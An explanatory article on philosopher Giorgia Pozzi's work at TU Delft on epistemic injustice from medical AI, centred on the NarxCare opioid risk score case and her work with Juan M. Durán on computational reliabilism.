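# Giorgia Pozzi: philosopher of medical AI and epistemic injustice at TU Delft

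## Who is Giorgia Pozzi, and how did she come to study medical AI?

Giorgia Pozzi is a philosopher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands who works on the ethics and epistemology of artificial intelligence in medicine. Epistemology is the study of knowledge and of what justifies belief. Most of Pozzi's work concerns machine learning, software that finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to classify new cases or predict outcomes. Physicians can use such software to help diagnose patients, predict the course of a disease or choose a treatment.

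Pozzi studies how medical AI affects the standing of patients and physicians, especially patients, whose accounts of their own symptoms may now be weighed against a computed result. She calls the wrong that can follow epistemic injustice, a term the British philosopher Miranda Fricker uses for a wrong done to someone as a knower, a person who receives, holds and passes on knowledge. Pozzi's main example is software that scores American patients for their risk of misusing opioids, and she has since written about chatbots and physicians who disagree with an AI system.

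### From Munich to Delft

Pozzi was born in Cesena, in northern Italy, in 1995 and studied at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität Munich. She finished a BA in Philosophy in 2017, a BA in Chinese Studies in 2018 and an MA in Philosophy in 2020. Her philosophy BA focused on moral philosophy and metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true). These dates come from her doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (Pozzi, 2024).

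Pozzi turned to AI during her master's degree in Munich. According to TU Delft's *Giorgia Pozzi*, a profile from her doctoral years, she concentrated on the ethics of new technologies and wrote her thesis on the ethical and epistemological implications of algorithmic predictions, so she was already combining ethics with epistemology. Fiorella Battaglia supervised her master's work, and Pozzi credits her with teaching her much about the topics that later became central to her doctorate. Pozzi seems to have turned to medicine later, since the profile describes her research as being about opaque AI systems in general and does not mention healthcare, while all the articles she published in 2023 are about medicine.

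Pozzi began her doctorate at Delft in September 2020 within SoBigData++, a research infrastructure for working with large social datasets, funded by the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme. Her promotor, the professor formally responsible for a Dutch doctorate, was Jeroen van den Hoven, and her copromotor was the philosopher of science Juan M. Durán. She thanks Durán in particular for teaching her the philosophy of science and epistemology of machine learning, and the two have continued to publish together.

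Pozzi defended the dissertation on 11 April 2024. The independent members of the committee were Sabine Roeser and Ibo van de Poel of TU Delft, Federica Russo of Utrecht University and Karin Jongsma of University Medical Center Utrecht. Behnam Taebi of TU Delft was the reserve member. Jongsma later became a co-author of Pozzi's, and Russo co-edited the handbook in which one of the dissertation's chapters appeared.

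### Her post at Delft

Pozzi stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. A biographical note to her blog post of 8 May 2024 (Pozzi 2024) gives her that title four weeks after the defence. *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi and Jongsma), an essay that grew out of an Oxford roundtable of 30 May 2025, also uses it. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio 2026), accepted on 16 January 2026, and *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma 2026), published online on 27 February, both list her Delft affiliation but give no job title. It is therefore safest to say that she worked at Delft as of late February 2026, and that her last dated title, from 2025, is postdoctoral researcher.

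TU Delft's *People* lists her in the Ethics/Philosophy of Technology section of the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management. The section's philosophers work on the moral questions that engineering raises. One of its specialities is design for values, an approach in which designers decide early which moral values a technology should respect and treat them as design requirements. Van den Hoven is closely associated with this approach, and Pozzi draws on a related one in her work on chatbots.

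She also belongs to the core research team of the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, of which van den Hoven is scientific director. TU Delft's *Our Team* lists her topics there as explainable AI, AI-induced epistemic injustice and medical AI. Her colleagues study subjects ranging from online manipulation and algorithmic fairness to military intelligence, but healthcare is a particular focus of the centre. The World Health Organization made it a collaborating centre after several years in which Delft researchers contributed to a WHO report on AI and ethics and helped with professional education. According to TU Delft Campus' *Center for Responsible AI in Health Care*, the centre also takes part in a laboratory for responsible AI with the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and the software company SAS. Another joint centre connects researchers from TU Delft, the Rotterdam hospital and Erasmus University.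 Philosophers at Delft therefore have hospital partners nearby. Pozzi helped to organise a workshop in Delft for September 2025, announced by 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities. One of her fellow organisers, Emma-Jane Spencer, held posts at both TU Delft and the Rotterdam hospital.

### Epistemic injustice and epistemic opacity

Fricker set out the theory in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. It starts from the observation that people depend on one another for most of what they know, so they constantly have to judge whom to believe. These judgements can be unjust as well as mistaken. Fricker describes two forms of epistemic injustice.

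Testimonial injustice means giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve for reasons, typically prejudice, that have no bearing on whether they are right. Pozzi gives the example of a woman who tells her physician that she is in pain. The physician believes that women are more likely to complain than men, discounts her report and refuses the medication she needs. The patient is left with pain that treatment could have relieved. She also suffers the harm that Fricker's theory describes, because the physician has treated her as an unreliable source about her own body because of her sex.

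Disbelief is often fair. As Pozzi says, someone who has lied on several occasions has given others good reason to doubt them, so a physician who doubts such a person does no injustice. Whether disbelief is unjust depends on the hearer's reasons. To show that a patient suffered testimonial injustice, one has to show that whatever lowered the patient's credibility was irrelevant to the truth of what the patient said. This is easy when the cause was a prejudice about women, but harder when it was a statistical prediction, which may well carry some information.

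Hermeneutical injustice arises before anyone has judged a speaker's credibility. It means being unable to understand or communicate one's experience because the shared concepts for it are missing or do not fit. Fricker's medical example is postpartum depression, taken from a memoir of the American women's movement. In the 1960s a young mother, Wendy Sanford, became depressed after her son's birth, and both she and her husband blamed her for it. A friend then persuaded her to attend a meeting where women discussed postpartum depression. In less than an hour, she understood that she had a recognisable condition with physical and social causes, and that her character was not at fault. Until then, she could have described her state to a sympathetic listener without either of them knowing what it was.

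In the introduction to her dissertation, Pozzi uses another of Fricker's examples of hermeneutical injustice, a woman who suffers sexual harassment at a time when no common concept of it exists. No individual has to be prejudiced for this kind of injustice to occur, because the fault lies in a society's shared concepts, which some groups have had less say in developing. A fairer physician can correct a testimonial injustice on the spot but cannot supply a concept that nobody has yet, so hermeneutical injustice needs a different remedy.

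Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd began applying this framework to medicine in 2014. They argued that ill people are especially vulnerable to epistemic injustice because prejudice can reduce their credibility, medical training privileges the physician's word, and some experiences of illness are very hard to put into words. Wellcome's description of *EPIC*, a research project on epistemic injustice in healthcare that the British foundation began funding in 2023, credits them with opening a new area of research.

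The discussion that followed was about patients and the physicians and nurses who care for them. Pozzi extended it to machine learning systems because, she argues, they take over work that human knowers used to do. She draws on the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who calls AI an epistemic technology because people design it for use in inquiry, apply it to data and have it carry out operations such as inference and prediction. A stethoscope also helps a physician know things, but a machine learning system can produce an assessment of the patient that contradicts what the patient says.

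Many of these systems are also epistemically opaque, meaning that a human cannot access or check their steps from input to output. This makes their results hard to dispute. Philosophers and engineers call such systems black boxes. A system may be opaque because it is complex, because a company keeps its method secret, or both.

Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a case from the philosophers Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens. A dermatologist examines a patient for skin cancer and reaches a diagnosis, but an AI system classifies the case differently with about equal confidence. If the second opinion came from a colleague, the dermatologist could ask what features of the skin had led to it and then look again. An opaque system offers no such explanation, so the dermatologist has little basis for deciding how much weight to give its result. The patient is in an even worse position,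 because she cannot contest a conclusion when even her physician does not know the grounds for it.

Opacity removes one of the ordinary ways of finding out that a result is wrong or rests on something irrelevant to the patient. It is not itself an injustice, though, and a physician may have good grounds for relying on a system without seeing inside it, such as a long record of correct results. Durán has defended a view of this kind.

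### The dissertation

In her dissertation, Pozzi asks how machine learning brings about epistemic injustice in medicine and how one might mitigate it. She describes this as the first systematic attempt to answer either question for medical settings.

Pozzi holds that Fricker's framework must be extended to cover medical AI. The classic case of testimonial injustice involves a speaker and a prejudiced hearer. Software has no prejudices in that sense, and it does not listen to the patient. In her analysis, the physician is still the hearer, but the system changes how the physician judges the patient's credibility. If the physician trusts a computed result more than the patient's own account by default, the patient can lose standing as a knower even though nobody thinks badly of her.

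Pozzi also insists that the problem is distinct from algorithmic bias, which had already received much attention. One of her examples of bias is a method American hospitals used to estimate how urgently patients needed a kidney transplant, which systematically lowered Black patients' chances of getting one. Epistemic injustice concerns who is listened to, and she argues that it can occur whether or not the system's output is accurate. Much of the criticism of her work concerns this claim.

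Ethical guidelines for AI commonly set out general principles, such as transparency and privacy, against which people then assess a given system. The European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI took this approach in 2019. Pozzi thinks it gives useful guidance but risks oversimplifying the social conditions in which people use the systems, and she notes that justice has received less attention than most of the other principles. She prefers to start with particular situations in which patients are disadvantaged.

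It is less clear how common such situations were when Pozzi wrote. She cites a 2021 review of AI in intensive care, by Davy van de Sande and colleagues, which found that most models had not got beyond testing and prototyping. She also recalls that systems for sorting COVID-19 patients looked promising early in the pandemic but did much worse when assessed later. Her argument for urgency rests more on where medicine was heading than on how much machine learning hospitals already used. The main exception is the opioid software, which was in use across the United States.

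The first part of the dissertation, chapters 2 and 3, identifies gaps in the existing debate. Chapter 2 surveys the literature on trust in AI. Pozzi found that philosophers had argued at length about whether a person can or should trust a machine, but had largely neglected how a machine alters the trust between a patient and a physician. Chapter 3 is about the habit of treating the epistemology and the ethics of machine learning as separate stages, first establishing that a system is accurate enough and only then asking whether its use is fair. Pozzi argues that this order leaves the patient's values out of the explanations a system provides. This can lead to epistemic objectification, the treatment of a person as a mere source of data rather than as someone who can contribute knowledge.

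The second part takes up particular forms of injustice. Chapters 4 and 5 apply Fricker's concepts of testimonial and hermeneutical injustice to the opioid software. TU Delft's page *Dr. G. (Giorgia) Pozzi* lists two 2023 articles on the same subject among her selected publications. Chapter 5 extends the analysis to physicians, who can also lose control over the meaning of medical concepts, although theories of epistemic injustice usually count them among the powerful. Pozzi coins the term "automated hermeneutical appropriation" for cases in which a system fixes the meaning of shared medical concepts without human oversight.

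In Chapter 6, Pozzi goes beyond Fricker's two forms to participatory injustice, an idea from the philosopher Christopher Hookway. It means unfairly keeping someone from taking part in inquiry in ways other than giving testimony, such as asking questions or forming hypotheses. Her example is Karim, a mental health chatbot for Syrian refugees. In Chapter 7, she argues that if a physician recognises only biological causes of disease, much of what a patient could say about her living conditions has no place in the diagnosis, however credible the physician finds her.

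Pozzi gives less space to the second half of the research question, on mitigation, than to the first. The abstract of *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (2024) describes the aim as a framework "to identify and, on occasion, mitigate" such injustices. The most specific remedy is in the chapter on Karim, where Pozzi proposes that developers treat taking part in inquiry as a human capability and check during design whether a chatbot would support or obstruct it.

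## What does she argue about opioid risk scores, and does the case hold up?

In July 2020, Kathryn, a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan, went to hospital in severe pain. WIRED told her story in *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021). She has endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the uterus grows elsewhere in the body, and had managed it for years partly with opioid tablets. The hospital admitted her and gave her opioids intravenously. On the fourth day, a staff member told her that the opioids would stop, mentioned "how high some scores are in your chart" and said she needed help unrelated to pain. The hospital discharged her while she was still suffering. About two weeks later, her gynaecologist sent a letter saying he or she would no longer treat her, citing a report from NarxCare, software that computes risk scores for patients.

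Kathryn came to suspect that her dogs' prescriptions had raised her score. Vets had prescribed opioids, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and barbiturates for her two older rescue dogs. Prescriptions for animals go under the owner's name, so she may have looked like someone collecting drugs from many doctors. Her explanation remains a guess, and the company behind NarxCare says pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score. She also took a benzodiazepine herself, a known risk factor for overdose when combined with opioids. A year later, she was still trying to clear her record.

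Pozzi based two articles on this case, both published in January 2023. In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi 2023), she argues that Kathryn unfairly lost her credibility because of the score. In *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi 2023), she argues that Kathryn also suffered hermeneutical injustice, because the software determined the meaning of the concept of addiction.

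### The databases and the scoring software

Pozzi often uses "PDMP" for both a prescription drug monitoring programme and NarxCare, the commercial software that reads its records. The programme is a state database that records which controlled substances pharmacies have dispensed to whom, and most states require physicians and pharmacists to consult it. NarxCare displays these records as charts and adds scores. Its maker, Bamboo Health, was called Appriss at the time of Kathryn's case. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 40 states and territories use the company to run their databases, but only somewhat more than 20 states use NarxCare.

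The software produces two kinds of score, both running from 000 to 999. Narx Scores measure a patient's exposure to narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, with a separate score for each. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) explains the calculation, which involves no machine learning. For a narcotic score, the software counts prescribers, pharmacies, doses and overlapping prescriptions over several periods of up to two years. It converts each count into something close to a percentile among the state's patients, then takes a weighted average. The company's sample patient averages 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps. With weights of 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2, the total is 504, and dividing by 8 gives 63. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions, here two, so her score is 632.

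The Overdose Risk Score comes from a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The company trained it on more than 5,000 accidental overdose deaths.

WIRED does not report which of these scores the hospital staff saw. Michigan had signed up for the Overdose Risk Score, but Kathryn may have lost her treatment because of a score that averages percentiles. Which one they saw makes little difference to whether someone wronged her, since a doctor can defer to either. But not knowing makes her case a less certain example of injustice caused by machine learning.

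### The score as a marker of trustworthiness

The testimonial argument starts from how doctors judge pain. If an X-ray shows a broken bone, the doctor has little need to ask whether the patient is trustworthy, but in chronic pain the patient's report may be the only evidence. The doctor then looks for what Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness, features a hearer uses to judge whether to believe a speaker. Being a gentleman was one such marker in seventeenth-century England, although rank had no bearing on whether a man told the truth.

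Pozzi claims that doctors now use opioid risk scores as such a marker. A score looks objective, which appeals to doctors when a patient asks for a drug that people also misuse. If the score is high, the doctor believes the patient less.

She gives several reasons why this is unjustified. The score relies on correlations across a population. People who obtain opioids from many prescribers may die of overdoses more often, but a particular patient with many prescribers may not be misusing drugs; she may simply have several illnesses. Pozzi holds that we cannot legitimately draw conclusions about an individual from population data without considering that person's situation. Physicians make a similar inference whenever they use a risk calculator, so her objection must be to relying on that inference without looking further. In Pozzi's reading, this happened to Kathryn, who knew that she was not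 addicted but could not make her knowledge count against the score.

The wrong then becomes structural. Pozzi quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, for whom exclusion is structural when institutions shut people out "without anyone having to decide to do so". If one prejudiced doctor refuses to treat a woman's pain, a colleague can in principle notice and step in. But if a score leads to the refusal, the next doctor will see the same score and have the same reasons to defer to it. No single doctor can correct the score, and the patient has nowhere to complain.

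The evidence that doctors treat scores in this way is thinner than Pozzi suggests. She quotes a 2017 study by Leichtling and colleagues, in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with "worrisome PDMP profiles" unless the condition was acute and verifiable. She also relies on interviews by Hildebran and colleagues, published in 2014 and 2016, in which one physician kept the PDMP secret from patients as far as possible and another would leave the room to fetch the report, then confront a patient who seemed to be lying. All these passages concern prescription records, and none mentions a score. The physicians in the 2014 study cannot have seen the Overdose Risk Score that Bamboo Health describes, because the company trained it on data running to 2016.

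It is still reasonable to expect scores to have a similar effect. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, infer this from research showing that PDMP data influence treatment decisions. But a list of prescriptions gives a doctor specific things to ask about that a three-digit score does not. A doctor who asked about each prescription might have learned about Kathryn's dogs.

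### Automated hermeneutical appropriation

Hermeneutical injustice usually involves a missing concept, but everyone in Kathryn's case had the concept of addiction. Pozzi relies on a second type that Fricker describes, in which a shared concept exists but misrepresents the person it is applied to. Fricker's example is a novel whose young narrator cannot recognise himself in the 1950s idea of a homosexual. Pozzi argues that opioid scoring meets three conditions for an injustice of this type:

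1. **Unwarranted epistemic privilege.** A physician who interprets a CT scan has a privileged position too, but training and experience justify it. NarxCare's developers decide what to count and how heavily, and so settle what "high risk" means. Patients and doctors cannot revise the result. Pozzi adds, following the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, that the system counts as effective when prescriptions fall, whether or not patients are better off.
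2. **Impaired understanding and communication.** Patients may not know that a score exists, and doctors cannot explain how it came about. The secretive and confrontational physicians in the interviews are her evidence for the effect on conversation.
3. **Disadvantage to marginalised groups.** The harm falls mainly on people whose accounts already carry less weight, such as women, ethnic minorities and people with substance use disorders.

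Pozzi calls the result automated hermeneutical appropriation because the system takes over, without human oversight, a part of the patient-physician relationship that people should control.

This also harms doctors. A doctor formally makes the final decision and takes the blame if it goes wrong, but cannot make it independently of the score. Pozzi applies the philosopher Morten Byskov's condition that people suffer an injustice as knowers only if the decisions they are kept from influencing also affect them. She thinks doctors meet it, at least in part. Fricker's own remedy, a more attentive and socially aware listener, will therefore not be enough, because the doctor who listens depends on the same system as the patient.

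Bamboo Health's own documentation supports the claim about shifting meanings better than anything Pozzi cites. One of its sample patients takes benzodiazepines for anxiety and has never received a narcotic, yet has a narcotic score of 30. The company designed the score this way to warn doctors that adding an opioid could be dangerous. Medicines for treating opioid addiction also count towards the Overdose Risk Score, so a patient's score can rise because she is getting treatment. Neither score measures addiction. But the hospital employee apparently took Kathryn's scores as a sign of a drug problem, so at least some of the shift in meaning happens when people read the number. Pozzi's phrase "without human oversight" leaves out this human error, which better training might correct.

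Pozzi's interpretation of Kathryn's case is also open to doubt. Fricker's narrator struggles to understand himself through a concept that does not fit, whereas Kathryn understood her illness and knew the label was wrong. At first she lacked information about her file, but once she had a likely explanation, she could state it clearly. Her difficulty was that stating it changed nothing, which is closer to testimonial injustice or to the lack of an appeals procedure.

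### Commentaries and replies

The testimonial article drew several commentaries, and Pozzi answered two in a reply that she reprinted as an appendix to her dissertation. According to Pozzi, Gillett objected that she idealises ordinary medicine, where patients suffer the same injustice without any software. She replies that she never denied this, and that her article cites research on racial prejudice in pain treatment. But software, she says, spreads the harm more widely and makes it harder to identify and contest. A doctor also needs some independent basis for judging whether a patient is trustworthy, and current practice leaves little room for one.

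Burns takes a similar point further in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, arguing that almost all of Pozzi's criticisms also apply to human judgement, and that nobody can inspect a physician's biases on a given day as precisely as a well-designed model. This is a good answer to the claim that software makes injustice harder to identify, because researchers can test one formula on a million patients but have no comparable record of the prejudices of thousands of doctors. However, this only helps if outsiders have access to the formula and someone has the power to change it. Burns accepts that current opioid scores may not be rigorous in this sense.

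According to Pozzi, Nguyen argued that the core problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated result over other evidence. If so, the remedy would be to train doctors in the limits of these systems. Pozzi agrees that the bias matters but says that even a critical doctor would find it extremely hard to go against the score, because the law requires physicians to observe PDMP recommendations. This overstates the law as WIRED describes it, which in most states requires doctors only to consult the database. But a weaker version of her reply holds, because doctors can face prosecution for prescribing more than their peers or for prescribing to patients deemed high risk, and training would not remove the fear of prosecution.

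Other commentators proposed an Ubuntu perspective, drawing on a southern African tradition that understands persons through their relationships with others.

### What goes into the score

Pozzi, citing Oliva, describes NarxCare as a black box that draws on a patient's criminal history, history of sexual abuse, method of payment, distance travelled to a doctor and number of prescribers. The company's promotional material said that its model might include medical claims and criminal justice data. But in the same WIRED report that Pozzi uses for Kathryn's story, the company said that no state had chosen to add such data and that all scores were based only on the state databases. Bamboo Health now says that NarxCare has never contained criminal history, medical claims, sexual assault history or health records, and that its analytics don't use payment method.

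The 2023 documentation lists nine inputs to the Overdose Risk Score. Each measures either a dose of opioids or sedatives or the number of prescribers or pharmacies. The total opioid dose over the past year carries the most weight, at about 25 to 30%.

If the list is right, an important part of Pozzi's third condition fails. She argues that women score higher by default because a history of sexual abuse raises the score, and that criminal history disadvantages racial minorities, but neither history is an input. Distance isn't an input either, so her example of the rural patient who travels a long way fails on that point. Her example of the seriously ill patient with several specialists still holds, because prescribers and pharmacies do affect the score. Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, cites a validation study by Cochran and colleagues in which patients whom the overdose metric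 wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. The best-supported worry is therefore about sick and disabled people. Race and sex could still matter indirectly, but McElfresh and colleagues found no public analysis of how the score performs in different groups.

Pozzi had reason to complain of secrecy in January 2023, eight months before the company issued this documentation. But the company chose this secrecy. Anyone with the weights could work out a logistic regression with nine inputs by hand. The company has published only approximate weights for some inputs, and it describes a second version of the model in separate materials.

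### How often a high score is right

Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the model from its published description. They used California's prescription database and a national set of insurance claims, and tested more complex methods alongside logistic regression. They focused on precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Bamboo Health reports a precision of 0.75, while the reconstructions reached between 0.01 and 0.32. For every 100 patients flagged, that means 25 false flags by the company's figure and between 68 and 99 in the reconstructions.

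Wang and colleagues warn against a direct comparison. The company's model predicts overdose deaths. The California data contain no diagnoses, so the researchers used treatment with medication for opioid addiction as a stand-in. With the insurance data, they predicted a broader set of opioid-related harms, but those data had no pharmacy identifiers and did not include patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They suggest that undisclosed inputs or processing steps may explain the gap, but do not claim that NarxCare's results are wrong.

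A simpler explanation for much of it is that precision depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Bamboo Health reports that its model flagged 57% of the patients who died and left 81% of the others unflagged. If 5,000 of 10,000 patients had died, the model would flag 2,850 of them and 950 of the others, which gives exactly the reported precision of 75%. But in the company's training data, only about 1 patient in 100 had died. Among 10,000 such patients, the model would flag 57 of the 100 who died and 1,881 of the 9,900 who did not, so about 3 flags in 100 would be correct.

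| Basis of the figure | Correct flags per 100 | False flags per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision reported by Bamboo Health | 75 | 25 |
| Same model if 1 patient in 100 has the outcome | 3 | 97 |
| Same model if 1 patient in 9 has the outcome | 27 | 73 |
| Reconstructions by Wang and colleagues | 1 to 32 | 68 to 99 |

The outcome occurred in about 1 in 100 patients in the California data and 1 in 9 in the insurance data. From the company's own figures, one would therefore expect results much like those Wang and colleagues obtained. Those results can be explained without hidden ingredients, but a doctor can learn almost nothing from the 75% about the patient they are seeing.

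A high score does carry some information. In the training data, 392 of the 3,565 patients who scored 600 or more had died (11%), compared with under 1% of those who scored below 200. A doctor has good reason to be careful with such a patient. The model did much worse on later data from a second state, where the company reports a precision of 52%. The reported figures again imply that half the sample had died, so flagging people at random would have achieved 50%. Bamboo Health points out that illicit opioids, which do not appear in prescription databases, had by then become a much larger cause of death.

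McElfresh and colleagues found only three independent studies of the score, all on small groups of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. These found the score somewhat predictive and comparable to simpler warning signs. The Cochran study recruited 1,523 people collecting opioids from pharmacies, and Bamboo Health says its lead author judged the score a useful initial screening tool. As of July 2023, nobody had tested whether using the score improves patients' health. The US veterans' health service, by contrast, has run randomised evaluations of its own opioid risk tool.

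### Does the argument need the score to be inaccurate?

Pozzi holds that even an accurate score can cause this injustice. Hummel, a philosopher at the University of Lucerne, thinks accuracy matters a great deal. Testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense requires prejudice, and he objects that critics of medical AI tend to presume it without showing it. Automation bias is not in itself prejudice, and a doctor who gives less weight to a patient's word may be responding properly to better evidence. Hummel therefore asks how accurate a system is compared with the judgement it would replace, and whether using it leads to better care. He still accepts NarxCare as a case of epistemic injustice, because of its problems with accuracy.

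Whether Pozzi's argument needs the score to be weak evidence depends on what the patient is saying. It does if the patient denies misusing opioids. If a score could identify misuse almost perfectly, a doctor would have a valid reason to doubt that denial, and Pozzi allows disbelief for valid reasons. Judging by the published figures, the score is weak evidence, and it was built to indicate the risk of death, not misuse.

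Now suppose she says she is in severe pain. A person can be both in agony and at high risk of an overdose, so even a perfect overdose score would give the doctor little reason to disbelieve her. The doctor might still refuse the drug because it is too dangerous, but could say so and discuss other treatments. Treating even an accurate score as a sign that she is lying about her pain would be unjust. This is the strongest part of Pozzi's case, although Pozzi does not separate the two situations.

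Pozzi's concern about contesting a score does not depend on the scores being inaccurate either, because patients need some way to find out whether theirs are wrong. Patients cannot open NarxCare themselves. Bamboo Health says they can request their prescription data from the state and ask its administrator to correct mistakes. But if prescriptions for animals properly go under the owner's name, Kathryn's record may not have contained a mistake.

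## What has she worked out with Juan M. Durán?

Juan M. Durán is a philosopher of science at TU Delft who first worked on computer simulations and more recently on machine learning. He co-supervised Pozzi's doctorate and is her most frequent co-author. Their joint work includes two articles and a handbook chapter. They also edited *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning*, a 506-page open-access collection in Springer's Synthese Library. The hardcover came out on 9 December 2025, but the book's official publication year is 2026.

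### Computational reliabilism

Durán is best known for computational reliabilism, the view that one can be justified in believing an opaque system's output because the system is shown to be reliable, without seeing inside it. Many philosophers and computer scientists think that someone must first find out how the system works inside.

The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process. In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Durán and Nico Formanek give the example of Peter, who is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers usually gives the right answer. They applied the idea to computer simulations, and Durán and Karin Jongsma extended it to medical AI in 2021. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), a chapter of the edited collection, Durán calls the view externalist. He looks for the justification of an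 output outside the algorithm's functions and variables, whereas transparency relies on what one can show about them.

Durán and Pozzi (2025) argue in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* that transparency is not enough. Engineers often explain an opaque system with a second program that shows which inputs mattered most. But the second program may be biased or leave something out, so someone has to check it, perhaps with a third. Either this continues until humans can inspect the last program, which makes the process too cumbersome to be useful, or people accept one of the programs on faith. Knowing how a system reached a result also does not show that the result is right. A program may report that it classified a mole as melanoma because the mole was large and asymmetrical, but the diagnosis may still be wrong.

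Durán and Pozzi look instead to three kinds of evidence, which they call reliability indicators:

- **Technical performance:** how well developers collected the data, built the system and tested its accuracy.
- **Scientific practice:** how far the system draws on accepted theories and findings.
- **Scrutiny by others:** whether its results survive debate, replication and independent testing.

Their example of scrutiny is BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the BenevolentAI team became more cautious about recommending it for them, without anyone needing to inspect the system's internal workings.

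A physician can therefore have good reason to believe an opaque system. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which extends the theory to teams of people and AI systems, calls such reasons defeasible, meaning that further information can override them. On this view, opacity alone would not discredit an opioid risk score, but the shortage of independent validation would count heavily against it.

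Durán and Pozzi raise two objections to the theory themselves. Suppose a generally reliable system tells one cancer patient that she is healthy. The theory still counts the system as reliable, but it is unclear whether physicians may keep relying on it as before. Their second objection is the "tyranny of the few". Researchers rarely have every relevant indicator, so the few they have may count for too much. Durán and Pozzi recommend gathering many different indicators but cannot say how many would be enough.

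Alvarado (2024) raises three further challenges in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*. The first is how justification passes from the things that make a system count as reliable to the beliefs people form by using it. The second is that an artefact's reliability depends on features inside it, which a black box hides. The third is opacity about errors. The second seems the most serious for medicine, because a system can pass every external test by relying on a quirk of the test hospital's data and then fail elsewhere. A defender of Durán's view can answer that testing in more hospitals would reveal this, but the problem stays hidden until someone does that testing.

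*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds a practical difficulty. If a physician and a system disagree, computational reliabilism seems to recommend following whichever is more reliable, but which one that is can depend on the level of comparison. For example, a system might outperform physicians in general but do worse than a particular specialist with a particular kind of patient. The theory does not yet specify which comparison to use.

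### When a good recommendation is wrong for the patient

Even if a physician has every reason to believe an output, acting on it may be wrong. Pozzi and Durán (2024), in *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, argue that much of the literature on AI ethics has no good way of dealing with this. They call the usual approach the "informativeness account", in which knowledge about a system informs the ethical assessment of it, but ethical considerations do not affect the assessment of its outputs.

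Their main example is a widely cited map of the debate that Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues published in 2016. It lists three problems with the evidence algorithms produce (it may be inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided) and two ethical problems (unfair outcomes and effects on people's autonomy and privacy). A sixth problem, tracing responsibility, spans both groups. Pozzi and Durán accept that poor evidence can lead to ethical problems, but they object that the map includes no link from ethical problems back to problems with evidence.

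They illustrate this with an imaginary system called med+ML. It examines an image of a patient's mole and reports an 89% chance of melanoma, explaining that the mole is 98% asymmetrical and 8 mm long. It then recommends chemotherapy. Pozzi and Durán stipulate that the diagnosis is reliable, the treatment suitable and the explanation good. But chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which physicians may treat with a blood transfusion, and this patient's values rule out transfusions.

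The physician can still justifiably believe that chemotherapy is biologically the best treatment. But she can no longer believe that it is the best one for this patient, and she would not be morally justified in giving it. Pozzi and Durán conclude that the patient's values should affect which explanation the physician accepts. The system should take the refusal as input and recommend another treatment, such as surgery, with reasons that fit it.

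If the system cannot do this, it has no way to use the patient's refusal of the treatment, and it produces the same recommendation again. Pozzi and Durán say that this amounts to epistemic objectification. They take the idea from Fricker, who distinguishes informants from sources of information. A patient who describes her symptoms is an informant, while a patient whose blood a laboratory tests is a source of information. Treating someone as a source is wrong only when she is treated as nothing more, and med+ML can use the patient's test results but not her decision about transfusions.

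In Fricker's theory, prejudice causes this wrong. Pozzi and Durán drop that requirement, since the physician in their example plays no active part. Hummel does not discuss this article, but his objection about prejudice applies to it too. Without prejudice, Pozzi and Durán need another reason to call the patient's exclusion an epistemic injustice and not simply a failure to respect her autonomy, which is already a principle of medical ethics. In her blog post *Automated epistemic objectification in healthcare* (2024), Pozzi insists that such harms are distinct from the ethical concerns people already discuss. The article's example does not quite establish this, because the patient can tell her physician about her refusal and the physician can believe her.

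Pozzi and Durán give two answers to the objection that physicians can ignore the output. The first is that physicians may be unable to override the system. They distinguish medical machine learning from instruments such as MRI scanners because it can take over the physician's role in producing knowledge. Their evidence is the opioid software, whose results they say physicians are compelled to act on. This overstates the law, as Pozzi's reply to Nguyen did. *Why are human epistemic agents not displaced in machine learning scientific inquiries?* (2026), a chapter in Durán and Pozzi's own collection, examines how people design and use these systems and rejects the idea that they displace humans in science. This does not refute Pozzi and Durán's claim about medicine, since a scientist who builds a model has more control over it than a physician whose hospital bought one.

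Their second answer holds even if the physician can ignore the system's output. Rejecting chemotherapy protects the patient from the wrong treatment but leaves her cancer untreated. The physician must then find a treatment that works without transfusions, which may be difficult, and a powerful system could help here.

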